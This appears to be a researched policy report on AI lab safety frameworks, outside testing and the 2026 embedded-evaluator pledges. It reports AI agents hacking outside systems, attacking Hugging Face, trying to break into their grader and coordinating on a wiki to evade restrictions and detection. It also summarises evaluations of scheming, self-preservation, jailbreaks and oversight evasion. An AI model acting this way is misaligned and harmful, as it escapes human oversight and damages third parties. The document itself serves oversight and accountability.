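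Williams and Freund describe the change as a switch of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals' were weak. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two policies would have the same result if Anthropic always knew what its rivals were doing, but when it doesn't, safeguards stay strong under the old policy and weaker under the new one.

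Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on every developer, so a pause by one might make the world less safe. The companies "with the weakest protections would set the pace", it said, while the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

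Anthropic conceded in the policy that the situation it feared, a rival overtaking it during a pause, had not yet arisen. It dropped the promise because it expected to be unable to keep it. Williams and Freund report a further reason, which is easier to accept. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have meant a huge expense or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Removing that penalty makes it easier for Anthropic to be honest, but a declaration now also leads to less action.

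Three conditional promises took the place of the pause:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop delaying once it thinks it has lost its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.
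- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy for a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

A "highly capable" system is one that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that could upset international security. Neither promise to delay applies until Anthropic is about to have one.

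The second promise also depends on every competitor at that level. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google might all have such models and be able to show that they had contained the risk, while a fourth developer at that level published nothing about its safety work. Anthropic would then be free from its promise to wait until it had matched the other two. Anthropic acknowledged that it would often lack the information to tell whether its conditions applied. Outside evaluators working inside each lab could provide some of that information, so a lab has a reason to want its rivals evaluated even if no customer asks for it.

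The first promise lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead to do safety research. On current evidence, CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. A safety team seems unlikely to fix anything in that time that it could not have fixed before.

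### New reports and who checks them

Under version 3.0, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all released models, and unreleased ones that pose significant extra risk, and explains why the company decided to proceed. Williams and Freund write that no other frontier lab explains such decisions in a structured way. Anthropic could conclude in a report that the industry's risk was unacceptably high and still release its model.

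They doubt that such a report would have as much effect as a pause. Politicians would probably notice if a lab stopped selling, because that would show it believes its own warning, but a lab that publishes the warning and keeps selling is easier to ignore. Anthropic also sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to cut from the public version of the report. The policy requires outside review only when a model is highly capable and Anthropic has cut a significant amount from the report.

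When a review does happen, the terms are fairly good. Reviewers see almost everything and can criticise Anthropic publicly, provided they don't reveal confidential information. METR has already reviewed parts of the reports, although the requirement had not taken effect. Since February, Anthropic has also given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, the power to request a review.

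In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when none of the conditional promises applied. This is a softer version of what it removed in February. A pause remains possible, but outsiders could not show that Anthropic had failed to consider one.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published the same day, he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He also admitted that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

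That is a fair description of the text, since the exceptions were written into it. But many people took the pause as binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. The company benefited from that reading for more than two years. Mowshowitz wrote two *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* posts on the change. In the first, he examined how far Anthropic had broken its promises and how far it had benefited from people who relied on them. In the second, he advised treating the new version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

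Customers did not stand out among the people who felt misled, since Anthropic's sales more than doubled in the weeks around the change. The promise to pause probably mattered more to people deciding whether to work at Anthropic, support it politically or trust its next promise. An employee who had joined because the company would stop if necessary had made a much bigger commitment than a subscriber.

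Williams and Freund started out hostile to the new version and ended up mildly in favour. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which they already thought unlikely. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to a danger that already existed. Or it could drop the promise and say why. They preferred the third, because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than maintain a promise it won't follow.

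Anthropic's honesty about a promise that was never going to hold was an improvement, but it also gave buyers less reason to trust the next one. When Anthropic pledged seven months later to embed evaluators, anyone assessing the pledge had reason to look for the exceptions first. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have made small promises it was certain to keep, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a rule that the board must approve the release of the most capable models. Outsiders could have checked those easily.

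They also worried that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Many of those labs had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they could copy its reasons for loosening too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, however, had written their exceptions for competitors the year before, so they weren't following Anthropic.

### The argument over a race to the top

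In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, published nine complaints about Anthropic in response to the company's defence of a leaked draft AI bill. Four were about speed: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and the company's statement that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of its AI development tasks.

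Two of the others were about the frameworks. Calvin objected to version 3.0, which abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and to the Frontier Compliance Framework, which he called weaker than the main policy because it contained nothing binding about models Anthropic uses internally. The remaining three were a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft bill.

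Amodei replied two days later, on 21 October. More than 800,000 people had viewed his post when Constantin (2026) wrote *I take responsibility*. He said Anthropic's strategy had always been a race to the top. By showing that a company can build AI responsibly, it could "raise the bar for the entire industry", and the effect was far stronger if that company was at the frontier. According to Mowshowitz's summary of his answers to the nine complaints, Amodei considered the first four ordinary business that predated his call to slow the frontier, agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better, and defended the changes to the frameworks as necessary for flexibility.

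Besides the costly steps described in the previous section, his own list of nine included support for SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, support for limits on chip exports, detailed public reports on its models, and a recent gift of 5 percent of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. He said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed.

These examples show that Anthropic has made sacrifices for some of its principles. They are weaker evidence of a race to the top, which also requires rivals to change what they do. On chip exports, at least one rival, OpenAI, stopped supporting the controls, as Mowshowitz points out. Amodei said that competitors sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological filters as a selling point against it, presumably to biologists tired of having ordinary questions blocked. When a rival can win customers by advertising weaker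 safeguards, labs have a commercial incentive to loosen their own.

The delay of Mythos is Amodei's strongest example. Anthropic had the model in February but did not release it widely until June, when it had stronger protection against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence had access. Amodei estimated that Anthropic had probably given up much of a lead of several months. By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. The delay gave defenders some time, but the capability spread anyway, and Anthropic can't have been sure in February how long its lead would last.

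Critics say Anthropic kept its unilateral promise only while that was easy. The record supports them on the promise to pause, which Anthropic dropped as models were approaching thresholds that would have required much more expensive security and as rivals were close behind. The rewritten policy also removed a threshold for models that could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Under the old policy, reaching that threshold would have required the company to write a formal case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Seven months after the rewrite, Anthropic said Claude led about a quarter of its AI research and development. Leading a task under human supervision is not the same as replacing a researcher, but the company was clearly getting closer to the threshold it had removed.

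In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a harsher critic accuses Anthropic's leaders of repeatedly shifting their positions toward OpenAI's and of lobbying to weaken or kill useful regulation. The critic accepts that Anthropic's staff have strong shared values, but thinks it very unclear what the company would do when it mattered most.

The Mythos delay counts against the simplest form of the critics' claim, because Anthropic took a commercially costly precaution at least two months after withdrawing the promise that might have required it. But Anthropic chose this delay itself, for one model, and could have ended it at any time. A regulator or customer deciding how far to rely on the company would want to know what it will do next time, when its lead may be shorter and the cost higher. No promise now covers that case unless Anthropic is well ahead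 or its competitors are all careful.

CA23, who considers Anthropic's overall strategy deeply flawed, grants that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. The history of the frameworks supports this modest claim. Rivals and governments took up thresholds, scheduled tests and published policies, which are easy to adopt and look good to officials, but none of the large labs was willing to hold to an unconditional promise to stop. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation, because if no lab can realistically pause alone, only a rule that binds all of them will make any of them pause.

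## Outside testing of AI models from 2023 to mid-2026

Outside testing is far less of a burden on a lab than Anthropic's promise to pause development, so rivals should find it easier to copy. Most of the large American labs adopted outside testing between 2023 and mid-2026, before any of them had promised to embed evaluators, but they did so at very different speeds and on terms that customers would have struggled to compare.

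### The White House commitments

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its scaling policy, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, and Apple signed in July 2024. xAI isn't among these 16 companies.

The first commitment was to red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find out what harm it can do. Companies promised to draw on "independent domain experts" for every major new model release. The tests were to cover risks such as weapons, hacking, bias and a model's ability to copy itself. The White House didn't specify how many experts a company should use, how much time they should have or whether they could publish their findings.

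The July version of the promise also applied only to models more powerful overall than any the industry had already released. A lab slightly behind the leader could therefore keep releasing models without the promise requiring outside tests. The September version mostly fixed this by comparing each model with the company's own best one instead.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the White House's wording. Two researchers separately answered every question for each company, based on what the company had published by the end of 2024. If it had published nothing relevant, the answer was no. The two researchers agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

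| Company | All 30 questions | The three red-teaming questions | Evidence of outside red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | Yes |
| Google | 77% | 67% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | 33% | No |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | No |
| Meta | 67% | 67% | Yes |
| Average of all 16 | 53% | 35% | 8 of 16 |

Half of the companies had published no evidence that they had kept their promise of outside red-teaming, at least 15 months after all but Apple had made it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list. The six companies in the table are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. No other company scored above 53 percent, and Apple came last with 13 percent.

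A "yes" for outside red-teaming shows little about the quality of the tests. Anthropic got its "yes" by describing work with biosecurity experts and taking part in a public red-teaming event. A lab that gave outsiders six months with a model would have received the same mark. Some totals are also generous, because companies that don't make images or audio automatically passed the four questions on watermarking. Those questions gave Anthropic four of its 24 points, and without them it would have scored 77 percent.

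Companies disclosed least about how they protect their model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the detailed scores but none in the text. Either way, at least ten companies scored zero. Some secrecy is reasonable, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each passed two of the three security questions, so the others could probably have published more. The next lowest score, 34 percent, was for inviting outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying a reward for each one found.

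The study can't show that the commitments changed what any company did. The July signatories averaged 69 percent and the September ones 45 percent, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were closer to what the first group was already doing. No one was responsible for checking afterwards, and the researchers recommend that future signatories publish a report, perhaps after six months, on what they did to meet each commitment.

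### Agreements with government institutes

In August 2024 the US institute now called CAISI announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The agreements gave the institute direct access to the companies' models. Anthropic provided new models before and after release. Wang and colleagues gave no other company that had signed the White House commitments a point for sharing non-public information with the government.

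The next agreements came 21 months later. On 5 May 2026, NIST, which houses CAISI, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. Google made the White House commitments on the same day as Anthropic and OpenAI, but signed a testing agreement with the US institute much later than they did. Meta appears in neither announcement.

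The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that weren't yet available to the public. NIST didn't break down the total by company or timing, so outsiders can't tell which models CAISI tested before release. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which shows what a model could do if someone got past its filters. Officials from across the government can take part, and some of the testing can happen in classified settings, so a customer such as a hospital would probably never see those results.

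Customer pressure is a weak explanation for the 2026 agreements. By then the commerce secretary had made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing, so signing was a way to stay on good terms with Washington. A lab might also have worried about handing over its unreleased models. The June order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 came from the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs. Nothing public connects that order to CAISI's tests, but other labs could see that the department was willing to stop a sale.

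The UK institute tested models from the same two companies. It had an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It also tested OpenAI's GPT-5 for skill in hacking, biology and chemistry, and tried to break through the model's safeguards.

### Testers named, unnamed and missing

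The nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* and publishes the evidence behind the grades, which comes from public documents and a survey the companies fill in themselves. Comparing the 2026 edition, which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, with the one from late 2025 shows how each lab's use of outside testers changed.

OpenAI used the most testers in 2025. Nine organisations examined GPT-5, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and both government institutes. For GPT-5.5, in 2026, OpenAI named five, and METR also worked with the company on related risks without testing that model. Some testers received a version trained without the usual refusals. Anthropic, the lab best known for safety, named only the UK institute and Apollo for Sonnet 4.5, and only the UK institute for Claude Opus 4.7. The panel that graded the companies put OpenAI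 ahead of Anthropic on assessing risk. More testers don't necessarily mean deeper testing, though. The UK institute was able to read Opus 4.7's full written reasoning while looking for signs of misbehaviour, which a short test of its answers would not have allowed.

Google DeepMind became more open about who tested its models. In 2025 it told the institute that outside groups had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it didn't name them. The groups sent their data to Google, whose own staff judged how serious the findings were and wrote the reports. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it named Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but the longest test lasted two to three weeks, down from three to five.

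Meta improved most. It had promised the White House independent testing, but the 2025 evidence includes no mention of outside tests of its Llama 4 model. This may not have broken the promise, because the July 2023 version didn't cover models that were behind the best in the industry. For Muse Spark, released in April 2026, Meta named eight outside organisations.

xAI went the other way. In 2025 it said that outsiders had tested Grok 4 for more than five weeks, with access to a version without the usual refusals. That would have been the longest test any of the companies reported, but xAI didn't name the testers, so nobody could ask them about it. The safety documentation for its next model, Grok 4.1, doesn't specify any outside testing, and xAI didn't answer the institute's 2026 survey. Its signature on the CAISI agreement that May may have mattered more than its silence, but it is a promise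 of future access and not a test of Grok 4.1.

Z.ai was the only Chinese developer to report any outside testing in 2025. It said a state research academy had looked at "general safety issues" in its GLM-4.6 model. It told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5. DeepSeek and Alibaba mentioned none in 2025 or 2026, and neither did Mistral, a French developer that the institute first graded in 2026.

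Several labs that did bring in testers fell short in other ways. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after the company's staff had started using the model widely. In 2026, Future of Life Institute reviewers still wanted OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before it begins. Google's safety card for Gemini 3.1 Pro referred readers to a report on the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, for much of the detail on its tests. The longest period OpenAI or Google gave any outside tester in 2026 was under three weeks, less than the 20 business days that the AEF-1 standard treats as a common minimum.

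Labs also controlled what most people would read about the tests. A non-disclosure agreement required an evaluator that tested GPT-5 before its release to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. OpenAI also had the final say on which excerpts went into its system card. It let testers publish freely about tests they ran on their own after release, and METR published a full report. Anthropic let its testers publish only after it had reviewed the text and possibly cut parts of it.

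Outside experts can also check a lab's own tests instead of testing the model themselves. The institute looked for companies that had commissioned independent experts to verify their dangerous-capability evaluations and judge whether they had interpreted the results fairly, but found none for the nine models it examined. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest, although they concern the company's reports rather than a particular release.

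### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. Each used the other's ordinary paid developer API, and each switched off some of the filters that normally screen requests and answers. The two companies mention relaxing only safeguards outside the model, though iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* describes the models as having fewer built-in safeguards. The models still refused what they had learned in training to refuse. CAISI and some of OpenAI's contractors have had deeper access than the two companies gave each other.

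Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report Anthropic's half of the exercise in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, help with crime, attempts at self-preservation, unprompted whistleblowing and the ability to get around human oversight. They ran the same tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison.

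Most of the testing was automatic. The researchers wrote 250 starting instructions, and a version of Claude played the user, inventing a setting and fake documents as it went along. A typical conversation lasted 32 turns. Another copy of Claude then scored each conversation, usually without being given the name of the tested model. Claude was therefore comparing Claude models with a competitor's, which could have biased the scores even when the names were hidden.

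Bowman and colleagues concluded that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better overall, and o3 was the only one of the six models that didn't struggle with flattery. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. In simulated conversations, they helped with bomb recipes, shopping for nuclear materials and planning attacks on sporting events, often after a simple request. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 agreed to move a 68-year-old widow's savings into riskier investments because they would earn her adviser higher fees. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but took more persuading, and it was slightly more likely than the other models to report its simulated employer to outsiders.

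OpenAI (2025) tested Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on four things:

- **Following the right instructions.** The tests checked whether a model keeps to its developer's rules when a user tries to talk it out of them, for example by tricking it into revealing a hidden password. Claude did very well, slightly better than o3.
- **Resisting jailbreaks**, which are prompts designed to get past a model's training. Claude did less well than o3 and o4-mini.
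- **Avoiding invented facts.** Claude refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, and was often wrong when it did answer. OpenAI's models refused less and made up more.
- **Scheming.** o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall. Opus 4 did worse when it was allowed to reason first.

Both companies warned against treating these results as a ranking. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, which almost certainly explains why GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with their tools in about 6 percent of conversations. OpenAI had written many of the prompts on conflicting instructions to exploit weaknesses in its own models, which gave Claude an advantage. A buyer couldn't have used the reports to pick a supplier with much confidence. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 earlier that month, so the report on its models was already partly out of date.

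The exchange did not delay either company's releases, because all the models were already on sale. OpenAI found the tests mostly straightforward to run, while Bowman and colleagues wrote that this kind of coordination takes "substantial logistical investment" and would remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They thought it might be easier to publish test materials for anyone to use.

Each company also gave its rival a chance to publish unflattering findings, and gave it access to a product it might want to imitate. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools shortly before the reports came out. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken the terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models.

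Staff at both companies hoped to make the exchange a regular practice and wanted Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to take part. A year later, no second set of results seems to have appeared and no third lab seems to have joined. Early in 2026 the two companies and their lawyers worked on a legally binding contract, according to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* (2026), which relays a report in The Information. The contract would have given each company access to the other's commercial models, without letting it keep any of the other's data. One person familiar with the talks wasn't sure whether the companies had finished the contract before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and both companies declined to comment. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes the talks as still under way in September.

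Even this more formal version covered only models already on the market. In September Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, proposed that rival labs test each other's models before release. Amodei has worried that such cooperation between leading companies could break antitrust law, a risk a lab does not face when it hires Apollo. SBS reports that paying subscribers filed an antitrust class action on 20 September, after several chief executives publicly agreed on the need to slow AI development.

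### Who joined and what it cost them

The table combines the three kinds of outside testing. The two columns on pre-release tests cover the model that the Future of Life Institute examined in each edition, and "none mentioned" means only that the institute found no public evidence of such tests.

| Lab | White House promise | Agreement with the US institute | Tests before release, late 2025 | Tests before release, mid-2026 | Tests by a rival lab |
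|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2023 | August 2024 | 2 named testers | 1 named tester | Summer 2025 |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | August 2024 | 9 named testers | 5 named testers | Summer 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | July 2023 (as Google) | May 2026 | Testers not named | 3 named testers | None known |
| Meta | July 2023 | None announced | None mentioned | 8 named testers | None known |
| xAI | Did not sign | May 2026 | Testers not named | Not specified | None known |
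| Z.ai | Did not sign | None announced | 1 named tester | None commissioned | None known |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | None announced | None mentioned | None mentioned | None known |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | None announced | None mentioned | None mentioned | None known |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None announced | Not graded | None mentioned | None known |

Anthropic and OpenAI were early in every column. They signed with the US institute in the same month, so neither had a head start there that could have won customers from the other. Google joined the White House commitments at once but held back from the US institute until 2026. Meta accepted private testers before it had any announced agreement with the institute, and xAI did roughly the reverse. DeepSeek and Alibaba appear to have stayed out altogether, although outsiders can test their downloadable models without asking.

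Joining required fairly little of a lab. It had to share a model two or three weeks early, spend staff time supporting the testers and, in some cases, pay them. It usually kept the right to review what they wrote. None of the arrangements obliged a lab to delay a release if the results were bad. A careless lab could easily have accepted these terms too, so signing was only a weak signal of safety.

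In the two-lab example, the rival would have quickly copied a cheap pledge that won customers. Google and xAI took 21 months to follow the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, and Meta has still not announced one. Most likely, these labs weren't losing much business by staying out. Their buyers may not have cared who tested the models, or may not have known about the testing. Google and xAI eventually signed at the request of a government that also had the power to regulate them.

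## Anthropic's September 2026 pledge to embed evaluators and how rivals answered

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work permanently inside the company. OpenAI made the same promise within a day, a much faster response than the testing agreements had drawn. Both companies had just been through an embarrassing summer. Two weeks later, the leading American labs all signed a much weaker promise at the White House.

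### A summer of incidents

The attack on Hugging Face in July was the best known of several. That month Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and in early September it disclosed another case, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. At the end of July, 1,200 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacked the technical tools and institutions to control how fast the most advanced AI develops, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i test sui suoi LLM a valutatori esterni*.

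METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. The agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves so the group could succeed, and tried to break into the program grading them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Researchers then found an earlier episode that OpenAI had kept quiet. Its agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it as a message board to swap tips on avoiding restrictions and detection, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

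On 9 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. According to TecnoAndroid, Hubinger considers the risk from today's models low and worries mainly about models that improve themselves.

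### What Amodei proposed and what Anthropic promised

Three days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved swarm of agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wanted labs to slow down without ceasing to train models. He thought even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, because current models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn from them how AI goes wrong.

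His plan had three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check that the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished product.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may progress. Such an agreement could break antitrust law, so they would need help from governments.
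- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express describes four levels, starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons and ending with a full pause.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and immediately. The other two depend on it, because a limit on progress means little if nobody can tell who is breaking it. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not underground, where other countries couldn't detect them. From outside, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks just like one where it is answering users' questions, but an evaluator inside the company could tell them apart.

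Amodei also called on governments to require other frontier companies to match the first step. Although he has long argued for a race to the top, this request suggests he doubted that customers would push rivals into copying Anthropic.

Nolan reports that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. This is more than any lab had offered before, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both kept some control over what earlier testers published.

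The right to publish covers only "key findings", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. TecnoAndroid quotes a further assurance that Anthropic can't black out conclusions merely because they are unfavourable, but it can still black out material for other reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. Much therefore depends on who decides what counts as a secret, because information a lab considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk, according to Reuters' sources.

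Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is also weak because a bank must accept the supervisors its regulator sends. Anthropic chooses its own evaluators, and no law stops it from removing them.

### OpenAI's promise to do the same

Altman wrote on X that committing to independent evaluators with employee-like access was a great idea, "and we will do the same". According to Prothom Alo, he also said OpenAI would share more information soon. His promise matched Anthropic's on access, and no other competitor made an equivalent one. He didn't say how long the evaluators would stay, whereas Anthropic had promised to host them permanently.

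A few days later, OpenAI addressed publication by agreeing that assessors should have "editorial independence". It also said that labs and assessors should settle the scope and access before testing starts, that assessors should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and that labs could protect sensitive information. Contractors normally settle the scope of their work in advance, but employees don't. An employee who notices something odd in a training run can usually ask another team about it, while an assessor with an agreed list of systems may have to ask permission first.

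Anthropic and OpenAI had promised evaluators freedom, but as of 5 October both were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The labs worried that evaluators might take secrets to rival labs. One proposal was for lab employees to watch the evaluators as they worked.

Both companies disputed this account. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports, only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it acknowledged that it reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to the work, so the promise of 12 September did not apply in full to every evaluator.

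### Approval from the other labs

Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right" but, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, outlined no policy for xAI. He made no commitment to admit outside evaluators. He later said that research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could choose not to release new capabilities to the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding models back would make embedded evaluators more necessary, because outsiders can't test an unreleased model.

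Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, who writes a newsletter about AI. The only commitment to admit evaluators that Alberto mentions is Altman's, so Hassabis's reply, like Musk's, counts as support without that commitment. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, also voiced support, but Microsoft did not sign the White House document at the end of the month.

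Meta's Mark Zuckerberg didn't see a need for an industry-wide slowdown. Before the White House meeting, he made no commitment in his reply to Amodei's proposal. He was more positive about outside checks once they were part of the White House agreement. In a post on 30 September, he called it a "significant positive step" that every major American lab had committed to internal controls and several layers of audits and reviews, which he thought should give people more confidence in the technology. He welcomed audits in general but did not offer evaluators the same access as employees.

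Agreeing with Amodei did not require these companies to do anything, and the government showed no sign of making them do more. Within 72 hours of the essay's publication, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Nvidia designs most of the chips on which the others train their models. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promised four layers of checks:

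- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work;
- "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same controls;
- an independent committee of its board to receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and to make sure that the company fixes any problems.

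The third layer resembles Anthropic's pledge, but it asks for much less.

| | Anthropic's pledge, 12 September | White House Accord, 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the company | A team of outside evaluators based inside it | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| Access | Like that of the company's own risk-assessment teams | No level set in the clause on auditors |
| How long | Permanently | No period set in that clause |
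| What they examine | Safety commitments, incidents, and models in training as well as finished ones | Whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended |
| Who learns the results | The public, with no editorial control by the company | A committee of the company's own board |

Suppose a lab hires an accounting firm for two weeks. The firm confirms that the software monitoring the lab's AI agents raises an alert when it should, and reports this to the board committee. The lab has kept its promise about auditors, even if the firm never looked at a training run or spoke to a researcher and the public never reads the report. An evaluator with an employee's access could also find out whether anyone acts on the alerts, or whether the agents misbehave in ways the software can't detect.

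The accord goes further than the commitments that labs made to the White House in 2023. The labs promised then to allow outside red-teaming of new models, while the accord covers the company's own controls during training as well as after release. An auditor could therefore catch a problem with a model that the lab uses internally but hasn't yet sold. The board committee also makes particular people responsible for fixing problems, which the earlier commitments did not.

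The accord is not enforceable. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document doesn't name a common auditor or specify a testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

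### Whether the accord spread the pledge or lowered it

Amodei wrote favourably of the accord in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, saying that it "advocated similar steps across the industry". Mowshowitz also saw it as progress. He wrote in *AI #188* that it gave the labs permission to meet and agree on safety standards, and that it called on them to finish finding embedded evaluators. The permission matters because of the antitrust risk. But the passages of the accord quoted in the Western Journal call only for an external auditor or evaluator and do not mention embedding, so Mowshowitz's second point goes further than the quoted text.

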